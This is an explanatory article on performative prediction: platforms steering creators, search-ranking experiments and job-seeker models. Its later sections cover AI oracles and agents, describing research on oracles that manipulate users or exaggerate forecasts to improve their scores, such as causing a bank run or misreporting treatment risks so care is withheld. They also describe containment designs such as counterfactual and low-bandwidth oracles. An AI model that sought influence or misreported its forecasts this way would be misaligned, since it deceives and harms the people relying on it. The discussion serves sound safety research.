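People adapt to a platform only up to the surplus it gives them over their best alternative. If a creator earns $500 a month from recommended videos and could earn $400 on another site, she will spend up to $100 a month changing her videos to suit the algorithm. In the model Hardt and colleagues use, a monopolist's power is at most proportional to this surplus, so even a monopolist has no power if people have equally good alternatives outside its market.

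The surplus also determines how much a steering monopolist can cost its users. Suppose the platform gives each channel a quality score and recommends those above 50, the score at which a channel is as likely to be good as bad. Being recommended gives a creator a surplus of $100, and she can raise her score without making better videos for $10 a point, so she is willing to add up to 10 points. Channels that deserve scores of 40 to 50 then get recommended too. A platform that anticipates this sets the cut-off at 60. Only channels that started at 50 or above will reach it, so the platform recommends the same channels as it would if nobody had gamed the score, but a creator who started at 50 has spent her entire surplus on getting to 60.

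A single cut-off affects only the creators who need to reach it and find it worthwhile to do so. The platform has the most power when it can set a different standard for each creator, because it can then push all of them to their limits.

Suppose a second platform offers the same service and creators can switch freely. If one platform raises its cut-off, its creators leave for the other instead of changing their videos. If both cut-offs are above the break-even level, either platform can win all the creators by lowering its own slightly. Both therefore end up at the break-even level, where Hardt and colleagues prove that each has zero power. Similarly, in economics, price competition between two sellers of identical goods can be enough to eliminate profit. Real platforms are less interchangeable because a creator who leaves may lose most of her followers, so two real competitors would probably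 each keep some power.

Competition can prevent any single firm from steering people's behaviour without necessarily reducing the total effect of algorithms on it. If users spread themselves evenly over many identical firms, each firm has only a small share of a monopolist's power and does best by treating its data as given. The market then approaches a performatively stable model. If the firms colluded, they would regain a monopolist's power and choose the performatively optimal model.

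### How far search engines move clicks

Search engines rank ads by score, so two ads with nearly equal scores can end up in different slots. Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam used such near-ties in a 2015 study to estimate how much the top slot increases clicks. An ad there got 4.8 more clicks per thousand displays than it would have in the second slot, where the average was 23.3, an increase of 21 percent. Hardt and colleagues use the 4.8-click difference as a lower bound on a search engine's power over which ads people click, assuming that the ads one person sees don't affect what others do.

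Clicks on ordinary search results depend much more on position. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) wrote a browser extension that could rearrange a page of results before the user saw it. Over five months, 85 volunteers used it for their everyday searches and produced about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google. For each Google search, the extension randomly showed either the normal page or one of six altered versions. Three versions swapped two of the top three results. Of the other three, one hid the shopping box, one hid the box and the ads, and one hid both and swapped the first two results.

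On the normal page, people clicked on the first result 43 percent of the time. When the extension moved that result down one place, they clicked on it 24 percent of the time, and when it moved it down two places, about 16 percent. The effect seemed even larger on Bing, but there were only about 600 searches.

Boxes and ads also took clicks from the first result. The next table covers searches where Google normally shows a shopping box. The extension could only hide boxes and ads, so the researchers inferred the effect of adding them from what happened when it hid them.

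| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the first result loses |
|---|---|
| Adding a shopping box | 23% |
| Adding a box and ads | 44% |
| Adding a box and moving the result down one place | 53% |
| Adding a box and ads and moving the result down one place | 66% |

These searches accounted for only about 3 percent of the data, so the figures are less certain than those for simple swaps. They matter because of a European antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison services down the results while displaying its own in a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate what such a change could do to a rival that gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, 70 percent of them while it is among the top two results. If the change costs it about 53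 percent of those clicks (a fifth less than 66 percent, to allow for time in second place), it loses

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 30%

of all its visitors.

The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the sample may not be typical. The changes were also small, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them. The experiment therefore measured something like Leeper and Zha's direct effect, the effect of a policy change while people still believe the old policy is in force. If a search engine put poor results first every day, users might learn to scroll down, and the first result would draw fewer clicks.

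Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking only by clicks would therefore have found support for any of the orders in the experiment. In the previous section's model of a website, retraining eventually corrected a bad ranking because an item with a slightly higher score got only a slight advantage. Here, a result gets the full advantage of first place even if its score is only slightly higher, so a worse result could stay on top indefinitely. An experiment can reveal such a mistake by comparing how many clicks each result gets in first place. In this one, the result that Google normally ranks first got more clicks there than the second or third result did, which suggests that Google's order does reflect relevance.

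### Changing people and learning about them

Firms often try a model on some people before using it on everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a trial can establish when people respond to the predictions. In one of its examples, a navigation company tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In another, job centres in Bavaria use a model to choose who gets job training, and the employment agency then considers using it throughout Germany.

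Predictions can affect the sample, the population, or both. A model trained on an affected sample learns from people who no longer resemble everybody else. If predictions affect the population, the people the model is meant for change as soon as the agency starts using it.

The gap between a model's error in the trial and its error after release is largest when people in the trial sample respond to the predictions by making them more accurate, while people in the wider population respond by making them less accurate. Suppose a model forecasts that 30 percent of a group will stay unemployed, when the figure without the forecast would be 40 percent. Up to 10 percent of the group respond to the forecast, and nobody knows in which direction. At worst, the response lowers unemployment to 30 percent in the sample and raises it to 50 percent in the population. The forecast then looks perfect in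 the trial but is wrong by 20 points after release. If the sample and the population had responded in the same way, the error in the trial would have matched the error after release.

A random sample is unlikely to respond in the opposite way from the whole population. But a trial can mislead even if everyone has the same habits. On the drive home from the concert, a forecast of 12 minutes for the country road would probably come true if only a few drivers saw it in a trial, but not if every driver did.

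Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how badly a model can do in these situations. One part of their limit covers ordinary sampling error, another covers the flexibility of the model, and a third covers people's responses. This third part has the form

K(m/n)^{1/p}

where n is the size of the sample and m is the largest number of people in it whose data change in any round. The number p depends on how one measures the distance between datasets and is 2 in their case study. K depends on how strongly the model and its error react to the data, and it increases with repeated retraining. If responses are strong enough, it increases exponentially.

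A larger sample shrinks the first two parts but not the third. If 3 percent of people respond to the predictions, about 3 percent will still respond in a sample ten times as large. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. A job centre that helps more of its clients gets a weaker guarantee about how well its model will work for new clients.

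They also show that the first model has a tighter guarantee than retrained ones, because it was trained on data from people who had not yet responded to anything. Later rounds help estimate how many people respond. Suppose 3 percent of a sample of 10,000 respond in each round. After one round, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the rate in the population is below about 3.3 percent, and after nine rounds, below about 3.1 percent. The formula treats each round as fresh evidence, which is optimistic if the same people respond every time. The model with the tightest guarantee doesn't always have the lowest error, and in the lending example, retraining lowered the error slightly.

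### The German job seekers

In their case study, Rodemann and colleagues used a 2 percent sample of German labour records from 1975 to 2017. They took 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012 and fitted a simple model to predict who would stay unemployed. Fourteen days later, at least one of the characteristics the model used had changed for 1,816 of them (3 percent). From this the researchers calculated, with 95 percent confidence, that the retrained model's error on the original population would exceed its error on the sample by at most about 0.3 nats. An error in nats is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A model that assigns everybody a probability of 50 percent has an error of 0.69, so 0.3 is a wide margin, and nearly all of it comes from the response term.

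The researchers call the figure "a mere illustration". They had no record of real predictions, so they could not tell whether a prediction had caused any of the 1,816 changes. They also set two unknown constants in the formula to 1.

In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, they simulated giving job training to those with the highest predicted risk, varying the share trained from 1 to 50 percent. They assumed that everyone trained found a job. The upper limit on the gap between the error in the population and the error in the sample rose with the share trained, and they concluded that the predictions became less reliable.

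But this was a rise in the worst-case limit on the error, and they did not measure whether the actual error rose. By the formula in their appendix, the response term alone is 56√ξ nats, where ξ is the share of people who get training. That is 5.6 nats when 1 percent get training and about 40 when 50 percent do. With their settings, no model's error on any person can exceed about 5.3 nats, so the limit does not rule out any possible result.

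The actual error could fall as more people get training. Suppose that without training, 60 percent of the high-risk half of job seekers and 20 percent of the low-risk half would stay unemployed. The best possible forecast then has an average squared error of 0.20. If everyone in the high-risk half gets training and finds a job as a result, the error of the best forecast falls to 0.08.

The job centre loses its knowledge of who needs help, because its new records show no lasting unemployment among the people it considered high-risk. A model retrained on these records, without data on who had training, would rate them as the safest group, and the training would go to the other half. Absolute predictability has improved, but counterfactual predictability has got worse. The centre could prevent this by withholding training from a few high-risk people at random. With 50 such people, it could estimate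 the high-risk group's unemployment rate without training, with a standard error of about 7 points, but around 30 of them would stay unemployed when training would have got them a job.

### Users who think ahead

Users can also try to predict the platform. An applicant might fill her CV with the keywords that a company's screening software currently favours. If she expects everyone else to do the same, she might choose different keywords, because the software will give the popular ones less weight once the company retrains it. Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, study this kind of reasoning using level-k thinking, an idea from behavioural economics. Level-0 users don't respond to the model at all. Level-1 users respond to the current model, like the applicants in the lending simulation. Level-2 users assume that everyone else is at level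 1 and respond to the model the platform would learn from them. Higher levels continue the pattern.

Thinking ahead makes retraining settle faster. Let r be the ratio εβ/γ from the lending model, which has to be below 1 for the guarantee to hold. If a share α_k of users think at level k, each round multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most

α₁r + α₂r² + α₃r³ + …

With r = 0.5, getting a thousand times closer to the stable model takes ten rounds if everyone is at level 1 and five if everyone is at level 2. Level-2 users respond to the next model, which is closer to the stable one, so their behaviour changes less from round to round. The researchers found the same pattern when they mixed the two levels in a simulation based on the credit data from the previous section.

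The stable model is the same whatever the users' level, so nobody gains in the long run from thinking further ahead. Once the model is stable, each new model is the same as the last, so users at every level from 1 up do the same thing.

Users who look ahead can also make errors grow faster if the platform's influence is too strong for retraining to settle. In the one-number lending example with ε = −1.2, each round multiplies the size of the error by 1.44 instead of 1.2 if borrowers respond to the next model. These results assume that users know how the platform trains its model and what everyone's data look like, which few real users do.

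### Users who act together

A user acting alone can anticipate the next model but can't noticeably change it. A group can. Suppose a music service predicts how listeners will rate local bands on a ten-point scale, and their honest average is 3. Some fans want the service to predict 4, so that it recommends local bands now and then. If 30 percent of listeners join them, each has to report a rating x such that

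0.3x + 0.7 × 3 = 4

so x is about 6.3. Once the service retrains, it predicts 4.

Zhu and colleagues find that the benefit of coordination depends on how the group's goals relate to the platform's. If the goals are exactly the same, users already do what is best for the group by acting selfishly. If they are exactly opposed, the group loses as much as it gains by steering the model. Coordination helps most between these extremes, as with the music fans, who can use the service's pursuit of accuracy to get the particular predictions they want. Under some technical assumptions, the benefit is at most Φ²/(2γ), where Φ measures how far the group's data can push the model in a direction that helps its members, and γ is now the minimum curvature of the group's own payoff.

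Larger groups don't always do better. If the share of listeners who report 6.3 rises from 30 percent to half, the service predicts about 4.7 and recommends local bands more often than the fans wanted. Zhu and colleagues saw similar overshooting in simulations with the credit data, where a plan designed for 30 percent of a population worked worse when more people followed it. The group could fix this by reporting less extreme ratings as it grew. But when a group's goals were directly opposed to the lender's, even a plan adapted to its size brought each member less as the group grew. The model hardly changed when a few people misreported their age, but when a large group did, the lender's retraining removed much of the gain.

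A group that sticks to a fixed plan also steadies the platform's learning. If a share α of users follow the plan and the rest respond selfishly to the current model, the ratio r falls to (1 − α)r. With r = 0.9, if half the users join the group, the platform gets a thousand times closer to the stable model in nine rounds instead of 66. Its forecasts settle sooner, but they fit data that the group has chosen. The music service would predict an average rating of 4 and receive one, and unless the fans stopped, it would not learn that listeners' honest average was 3.

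## AI systems whose answers change the world they are asked about

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Some researchers have proposed building very capable AI in this form, because a system that takes no other actions seems easier to control. But people act on an oracle's answers, so one that enough people believed could affect almost anything they asked it about. A video platform, by comparison, mostly influences what its own viewers watch.

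The AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. Its makers want accurate predictions and argue about whether it will learn to manipulate people. Demski didn't intend any of them to be entirely right. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expect most oracles to have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers. A reward for accuracy can be enough to create this motive.

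### A reward for accuracy can reward influence

Suppose people ask an oracle how likely an event is, and either 50 percent or 99 percent would be correct if the oracle gave that answer. A correct forecast of p has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.0099 for the second. Both answers are honest, but the oracle's average error is about 25 times smaller if it gives the answer that makes the event nearly certain.

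A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster according to her forecast and what then happens. Let S(p, q) be her average score if she reports p and the true probability is q. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p

so that no report scores better than the truth, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. Squared error with a minus sign is strictly proper. So is the logarithm of the probability that she gave to what happened, which developers use to train language models. If forecasts can't affect events, a strictly proper rule gives her every reason to report what she believes.

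If forecasts affect events, there may be several fixed points, which are forecasts that are still accurate after they have had their effect. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves that some fixed points score better than others under every strictly proper scoring rule. For any fixed point, either all the higher ones score better or all the lower ones do. If the rule treats the event and its absence alike, the fixed point closest to 0 or 1 scores best.

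Designers could choose a scoring rule that favors one outcome. Under one strictly proper rule, a correct forecast that an event has probability p receives an expected score of (1 − p)², so an oracle that can influence the event does best by making it unlikely. That would suit a question about bank failures, but the designers would have to know which outcome they wanted for every question.

### The best-scoring answer is usually wrong

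The report that earns an oracle the highest score is usually not a fixed point. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that, unless the best-scoring report is one of complete certainty, it has zero probability of being a fixed point. Their proof covers smooth scoring rules and a broad class of randomly chosen response functions.

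Squared error shows why. If the oracle reports p and the event then has probability q = R(p), its average squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the oracle's inaccuracy and the second is the uncertainty in the event itself. At a fixed point the first term is zero, and a small exaggeration barely raises it because the error is squared. But the exaggeration can lower the second term by more, because it can make the event more certain, so the oracle can gain by exaggerating a little.

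*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* compares such an AI system to a trader who owns many tickets that pay out if a certain candidate wins. She may buy a few more at a loss if this makes the candidate more likely to win, because her other tickets then become more valuable.

The size of the exaggeration depends on the oracle's influence. Suppose the only fixed point is 60 percent, and each point added to the forecast adds α points to the actual probability:

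R(p) = 0.6 + α(p − 0.6)

| Influence (α) | Best-scoring report | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 84% | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 0.040 |

An honest oracle would report 60 percent in every row and have an error of 0.240. The score-seeking oracle's error falls as its influence grows, so its world becomes easier to predict in absolute terms. Readers get the least accurate reports in the middle of the table, where the report misses the true probability by 12 to 16 percentage points. At an influence of 0.9, the report is nearly right again, but only because the oracle has made a likely event almost certain.

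With two possible outcomes, the gap between the oracle's report and the truth is at most α/2 under squared error and about 0.22α under the logarithmic score, so the report is nearly accurate when the oracle has little influence.

Multiple fixed points make the problem worse. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, where

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

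If the AI announced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run, the actual chance would match its forecast. At 10 percent, its average squared error would be 0.09. But if it announced that a run was certain, the chance of one would rise to 94.6 percent and its error would fall to 0.054, the lowest possible. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty more heavily, but the best-scoring report is still about 97 percent. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore cause a run on a bank that would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10 percent.

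For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues show that designers who know a limit on the oracle's influence can use a different scoring rule to make the gap as small as they like. But the penalties for error then become extremely uneven. To keep the gap below one percentage point when α is 0.5, their method penalizes a small error near 67 percent about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50 percent. An AI trained this way might learn very little about events with even odds. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* constructs a simpler class of rules that deters manipulation, in a model that also includes audits.

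With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every response function with a given amount of influence. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 random response functions, the best-scoring report missed the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

### Seeking influence and drifting into it

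All of this assumes an oracle that compares possible answers by the scores they would lead to. Ordinary training doesn't do this, as Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. After each outcome, training moves the forecast towards whatever would have scored better given that outcome, without accounting for the possibility that a different forecast would have led to a different outcome. If this process converges, it does so at a fixed point, like the retrained lending model.

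In the newspaper example, if the AI repeatedly adopts the actual chance of a run as its next forecast, the forecast drifts to 10 percent when it starts below 60 percent and to 90 percent when it starts above. The AI isn't trying to cause a run, but whether it does depends on its first forecast.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, developers let the system try various answers and strengthen those that score well, including answers that score well because they changed the outcome. If scored by squared error, a newspaper AI trained successfully in this way would end up announcing that a run was certain. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a search over training settings can have the same effect if developers keep whichever settings give the best total score in live use.

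The distinction matters for safety. If an oracle only drifts, its designers can try to use it where the only fixed point is harmless, but an oracle that seeks influence will move away from even a harmless fixed point, as the table above shows.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways influence-seeking could arise without anyone intending it. A model might learn to search for high-scoring answers, or a model trained on historical data might behave differently once its forecasts can affect events. Economic competition could also favor influence-seeking models, since customers would presumably prefer the oracle with the best record.

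A predictor may not need a detailed model of itself to make a self-fulfilling forecast. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that believing in extremely accurate predictors could be enough. A machine that expects such a predictor's announcements to come true might find it entirely plausible that the predictor announces a crash and the crash follows.

### Early experiments

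*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents two simple tests of whether a training method leads a system to change its own future data.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round, but it lets the learner predict the other number perfectly in the next.

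Ordinary training passed the test, meaning that the learner did not exaggerate its forecasts to make later rounds easier. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This often led to high rates of failure, although the definition of error was the same. Comparing learners rewards exaggeration because a learner that has been exaggerating has an easier task when the comparison takes place, whereas an ordinary update gives a forecast no credit for making the next round easier.

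In the other test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. It should care only about the current round, so it should always defect. But some training methods led it to cooperate, which benefits its future self. One of them was Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the agent estimates how much reward each action leads to.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose users' interests change with what they see. Population-based training made those interests drift earlier, faster and further. It also changed the user base more for the same level of performance.

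As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that another learner would benefit from any influence it had. This worked in both simple tests but not in the news simulation. They deliberately built an opportunity for influence into all of these environments, so the results don't show how often real systems would find one.

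In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) deliberately trained agents to avoid surprise in environments full of disruption. Each agent learns a model of what it has experienced so far and gets more reward when its next observation is likely under that model. With no other reward, the agents learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling over, and escape enemies in a maze.

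These agents had to act to keep things calm, as a central bank does when it offsets each disturbance. Avoiding surprise probably worked so well because falling over or getting caught is both unusual and bad. But avoiding surprise doesn't always prevent bad outcomes, since a bank that has certainly failed is as predictable as one that has certainly survived.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

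Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism, in which part of the system occasionally hides the oracle's answer from its users. If the designers score only those hidden answers, influencing readers cannot raise the oracle's score.

Its answers are therefore private predictions, which can be badly wrong once people read them. On the night of the concert, it would predict a 12-minute drive on the country road, but people who believed it would take 39 minutes. The design is better suited to warnings, because people who ask which disasters are likely want to prevent them. By contrast, an oracle that scores well when its answer comes true might phrase a warning so that it becomes self-fulfilling.

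Hiding answers also has drawbacks. If the designers hide one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns only from that one. People may also react to the silence. Depositors could panic, for example, if a trusted oracle suddenly withheld its forecast for their bank. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* presents a version in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. Users then see every answer, but the oracle has to work out what would happen if nobody read them, and it may have little data on that, especially if people always listen to it.

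Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can contain, for example by making the oracle choose from a short list. This should make it much harder for the oracle to persuade its users to release it, which was their main worry. But a short answer can still change the outcome it predicts, since even a one-word prediction that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank.

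### Training that ignores the answer's effect

Developers could use ordinary training and avoid any method that takes into account how an answer affects the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson prefer oracles trained this way to ones that seek influence, because their answers are honest if training converges and they don't choose between fixed points to improve their scores. But the fixed point they reach may still be bad, as in the newspaper example. Developers can also accidentally undo the protection by training several of these oracles and keeping the one with the best record in live use.

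Sometimes there is no fixed point. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. Ordinary training would therefore keep pushing the forecast back and forth across the cut-off, as retraining did for the bank that gave some borrowers intensive help.

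A predictor that optimized its score would do more harm. It would forecast exactly 70 percent, so these patients would get no extra care and 90 percent of them would die. Its average squared error would be 0.13. If it forecast just above 70 percent, they would get the care and most would survive, but the error would rise to about 0.41.

### Asking about each possible action

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts of the death rate, one with extra care and one without. As in the epidemic example, the correct answers, 20 percent with extra care and 90 percent without, stay correct whatever the hospital decides. But the predictor can still get a lower error by giving a false forecast. If it gives the correct answers, the patients get extra care and its average squared error is 0.16. If it forecasts that 95 percent would die even with extra care, the hospital withholds the care. The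 predictor is then scored only on its correct forecast of 90 percent without care, and its average squared error is 0.09.

The hospital would never discover the lie from its records, because no patient of this type would get extra care. Every forecast that anyone could check would be accurate, so the hospital would have good absolute predictability even though it was disastrously wrong about the treatment it had rejected.

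*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent such problems in general. In some cases, even the forecast for the chosen action is dishonest. The paper offers two solutions.

One approach is to reward the predictor for good outcomes, such as the number of patients who survive, and add a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so that the predictor never gains by causing a worse decision. A hospital can count survivors, but, as Hudson points out, decision makers often find it hard to specify everything they care about.

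The other is to leave the uncertainty in the event out of the score. Suppose the predictor forecasts p for a group of n similar patients who get the same treatment, and a share p̂ of them die. Its penalty is

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in p̂. On average, the penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so correct forecasts of 50 percent and 99 percent both have an average penalty of zero. This gives an oracle no incentive to push an event from 50 percent to 99. It also gives the hospital predictor no incentive to misreport, but a false forecast about an untried treatment would still go unpenalized. The method also needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, which may not be available for an event such as the failure of a particular bank.

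The hospital could check the forecasts by sometimes choosing a treatment at random. But to give the predictor the right incentive for every treatment, it would have to give each one some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones. Hudson doubts that human decision makers could commit to that.

Conditional questions also have to describe the actions in enough detail. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant. Each forecast assumes she goes to that restaurant, so influencing her choice of restaurant can't make it come true, but the forecast can still affect what she orders there. If it predicts that she won't enjoy the meal, she may order something cheap and then not enjoy it. A bank run is even harder to specify, because it depends on the separate actions of thousands of depositors.

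### Predictors that compete

Hudson's own solution is to ask at least two predictors about each action and give each one its ordinary score minus the average score of the others. If the hospital chooses a treatment whose results are easy to predict, this helps all the predictors equally, so none gains an advantage.

For each treatment, the hospital believes whichever forecast is more favourable. Suppose one predictor falsely forecasts that 95 percent of patients would die with extra care. An honest rival can forecast 20 percent, and the hospital will then provide the care. The honest predictor's average squared error is 0.16 and the dishonest one's is about 0.72, so the honest one wins. A predictor that made a bad treatment look good would also lose, because the hospital would try the treatment and see the results.

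Hudson proves that if the predictors all know the true probabilities and none could gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the best action. The predictors are honest about that action, though they may still be somewhat wrong about actions that nobody takes. The method can also handle long, detailed lists of actions. A decision maker who repeatedly splits the list in half and asks which half to keep can find the best of a thousand options in about ten rounds. No other kind of scoring that treats all actions, outcomes and predictors alike can guarantee these results, so developers are unlikely to get them by accident.

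In a small experiment, Hudson trained neural networks to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated decision maker usually chose the action with the best forecast, and the training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing that choice. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all the actions soon fell sharply and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When the networks competed, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision maker did better.

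Competition also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. When Hudson retrained such networks, making a network compete against an identical copy of itself worked about as well as removing the reward for influence. Making it compete against a slightly different version worked faster and more completely than removing the reward. Hudson suggests that this was because, when two versions disagree about an action, the more accurate one gains if the decision maker chooses that action.

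The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information. In the experiment, small disagreements between the two versions did no harm, but two rival companies' oracles could disagree much more. Believing the more favourable forecast for each action would then be risky, because the decision maker might often choose an action that one of the oracles had overrated by mistake.

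## An AI agent whose actions are large relative to its world

An AI agent changes the world directly, for example by trading, setting prices or running machinery, whereas an oracle changes it only when people act on its answers. Nobody has a long record of an AI agent with as much influence over its surroundings as the Federal Reserve has over the American economy. This section therefore relies mainly on a small model from economics and on arguments about very capable agents.

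### Multiplier uncertainty

Suppose an AI agent runs a region's electricity grid and can raise the price of electricity when power is short. If it raises the price by x cents, demand falls by

y = m·x + u

gigawatts. The multiplier m is the effect of each extra cent, and u is the effect of everything else, such as the weather. The agent's best guess is that m is 1, with a standard deviation of s. The average of u is zero, and its standard deviation is 1. (All the numbers for the grid are invented.)

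Multiplier uncertainty is uncertainty about how strongly one's own action affects the outcome, and it matters more when the action is larger. If the agent's error about m has nothing to do with the weather, the variance of y around its forecast is

s²x² + 1

With s at 0.5, a 1-cent rise leads to a typical error (the square root of the variance) of 1.1 gigawatts, only slightly more than the weather alone causes. A 10-cent rise leads to a typical error of 5.1 gigawatts, which perfect weather forecasts would only reduce to 5.0. To get back to 1.1, the agent would have to cut s to 0.05. So if its actions become ten times larger, it has to know their effects ten times more precisely to predict demand equally well.

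### Brainard's case for caution

The economist William Brainard used a model of this kind in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967) to work out how strongly a policymaker should act. Suppose the grid is 10 gigawatts short and the agent wants to minimize the average squared miss, so that overshooting the target is as bad as undershooting it by the same amount.

| Price rise | Average shortage left (gigawatts) | Typical forecast error (gigawatts) | Average squared miss |
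|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 10 | 1.0 | 101 |
| 8 cents | 2 | 4.1 | 21 |
| 10 cents | 0 | 5.1 | 26 |

An agent certain about m would raise the price by 10 cents, but this agent is uncertain and does better with 8. It will probably fall slightly short, but its outcome will vary less. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, points out that this asymmetry is the only reason for caution. Uncertainty about the weather doesn't justify caution, because the weather adds the same variance whatever the agent does.

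The best response is a fraction of the full one. If t is the best guess of the multiplier divided by its standard deviation, the fraction is

1 / (1 + 1/t²)

For the grid, t is 2 and the fraction is 80 percent. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, notes that the fraction is 50 percent when t is 1. Even an agent that knows very little about its own influence should therefore act quite strongly, and Williams stresses that uncertainty does not justify doing nothing.

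Brainard also found that a policymaker should generally use every available instrument, even to hit a single target. Suppose the agent can set separate prices in ten districts, and a 1-cent rise in any one district lowers demand by about 1 gigawatt, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the agent raises all ten prices by 1 cent and the ten errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the typical error is 1.9 gigawatts instead of 5.1. If all the districts respond to the same news in the same way, the typical error is 5.1 again. Long-Term Capital Management's many positions protected it poorly for the same reason. So an agent with a lot of total influence may still predict well if it acts through many channels whose errors are unrelated. In Williams's model, both of the central bank's instruments work through the same channel, and the best policy uses the less certain one only after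 exhausting the other.

Uncertainty isn't always a reason for caution. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) found that a central bank should often respond more strongly when it is unsure about the economy, mainly because it doesn't know how long shocks will last. *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (Batini, Martin and Salmon, 1999) mentions that Brainard himself noticed exceptions to the case for caution, which can arise when the uncertain quantities move together. For example, an agent has more reason to raise prices during the worst shortages if that is when price rises work best.

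Caution can also change what other people do. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, argue that Brainard's advice is wise in general but makes a central bank too cautious. Similarly, grid customers who expected only mild price rises could have less reason to save electricity in advance, which would make the shortages worse.

### What one large action teaches

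So far the agent has learned nothing from its own actions, but large actions are very informative. After a 10-cent price rise, an unexpected gigawatt of demand changes the agent's estimate of m by only about a tenth, so changes in demand due to weather cause little error in the estimate.

The agent starts with a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1/0.5² = 4. Observing the result of a price rise of x cents adds x² to the precision, so a 10-cent rise raises it to 104. This cuts s from 0.5 to 1/√104, or about 0.1. The next 10-cent rise then has a typical error of 1.4 gigawatts instead of 5.1, and after ten such rises the typical error falls to 1.05. The agent would need a hundred 1-cent rises to learn as much as it does from one 10-cent rise.

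This works for actions of any size, so a powerful agent in this world would make one large error and then predict well. If the agent takes the same action twice, its error about m adds x²/(4 + x²) to the variance of its second prediction error. That amount is always less than 1, so the typical second error is never more than about 1.4, even if the first prediction was off by a hundred.

An agent that keeps growing never gets to repeat itself, though. Suppose each price rise is g times as large as the one before. After many rounds, the agent's precision is close to x²/(1 − 1/g²), where x is the latest rise. The next rise is gx, so the variance it adds is

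g²x² × (1 − 1/g²)/x² = g² − 1

Adding 1 for the weather gives g², so the typical error settles at g gigawatts. That is 1.1 gigawatts for an agent whose actions grow by 10 percent each round, 2 for one whose actions double, and 10 for one whose actions grow tenfold. In this version of the model, an agent's errors depend on how fast its influence is growing and hardly at all on how large it already is.

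### When actions change their own effects

The learning calculation assumes that m stays the same, but a large price rise could change how customers respond to the next one. Some would buy batteries, others would insulate their homes, and a few factories might leave. This is a small example of the Lucas critique, because the agent's estimate of m describes customers who hadn't yet been through the rise.

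The following extension is only an illustration, and it doesn't come from Brainard. Suppose that after each rise of x cents, m changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of kx. The agent learns from every rise, but each rise also makes part of what it has learned out of date. If it keeps making rises of the same size, its typical error settles at these values, in gigawatts:

| Size of each rise | m never changes | m changes, k = 0.01 | m changes, k = 0.001 |
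|---|---|---|---|
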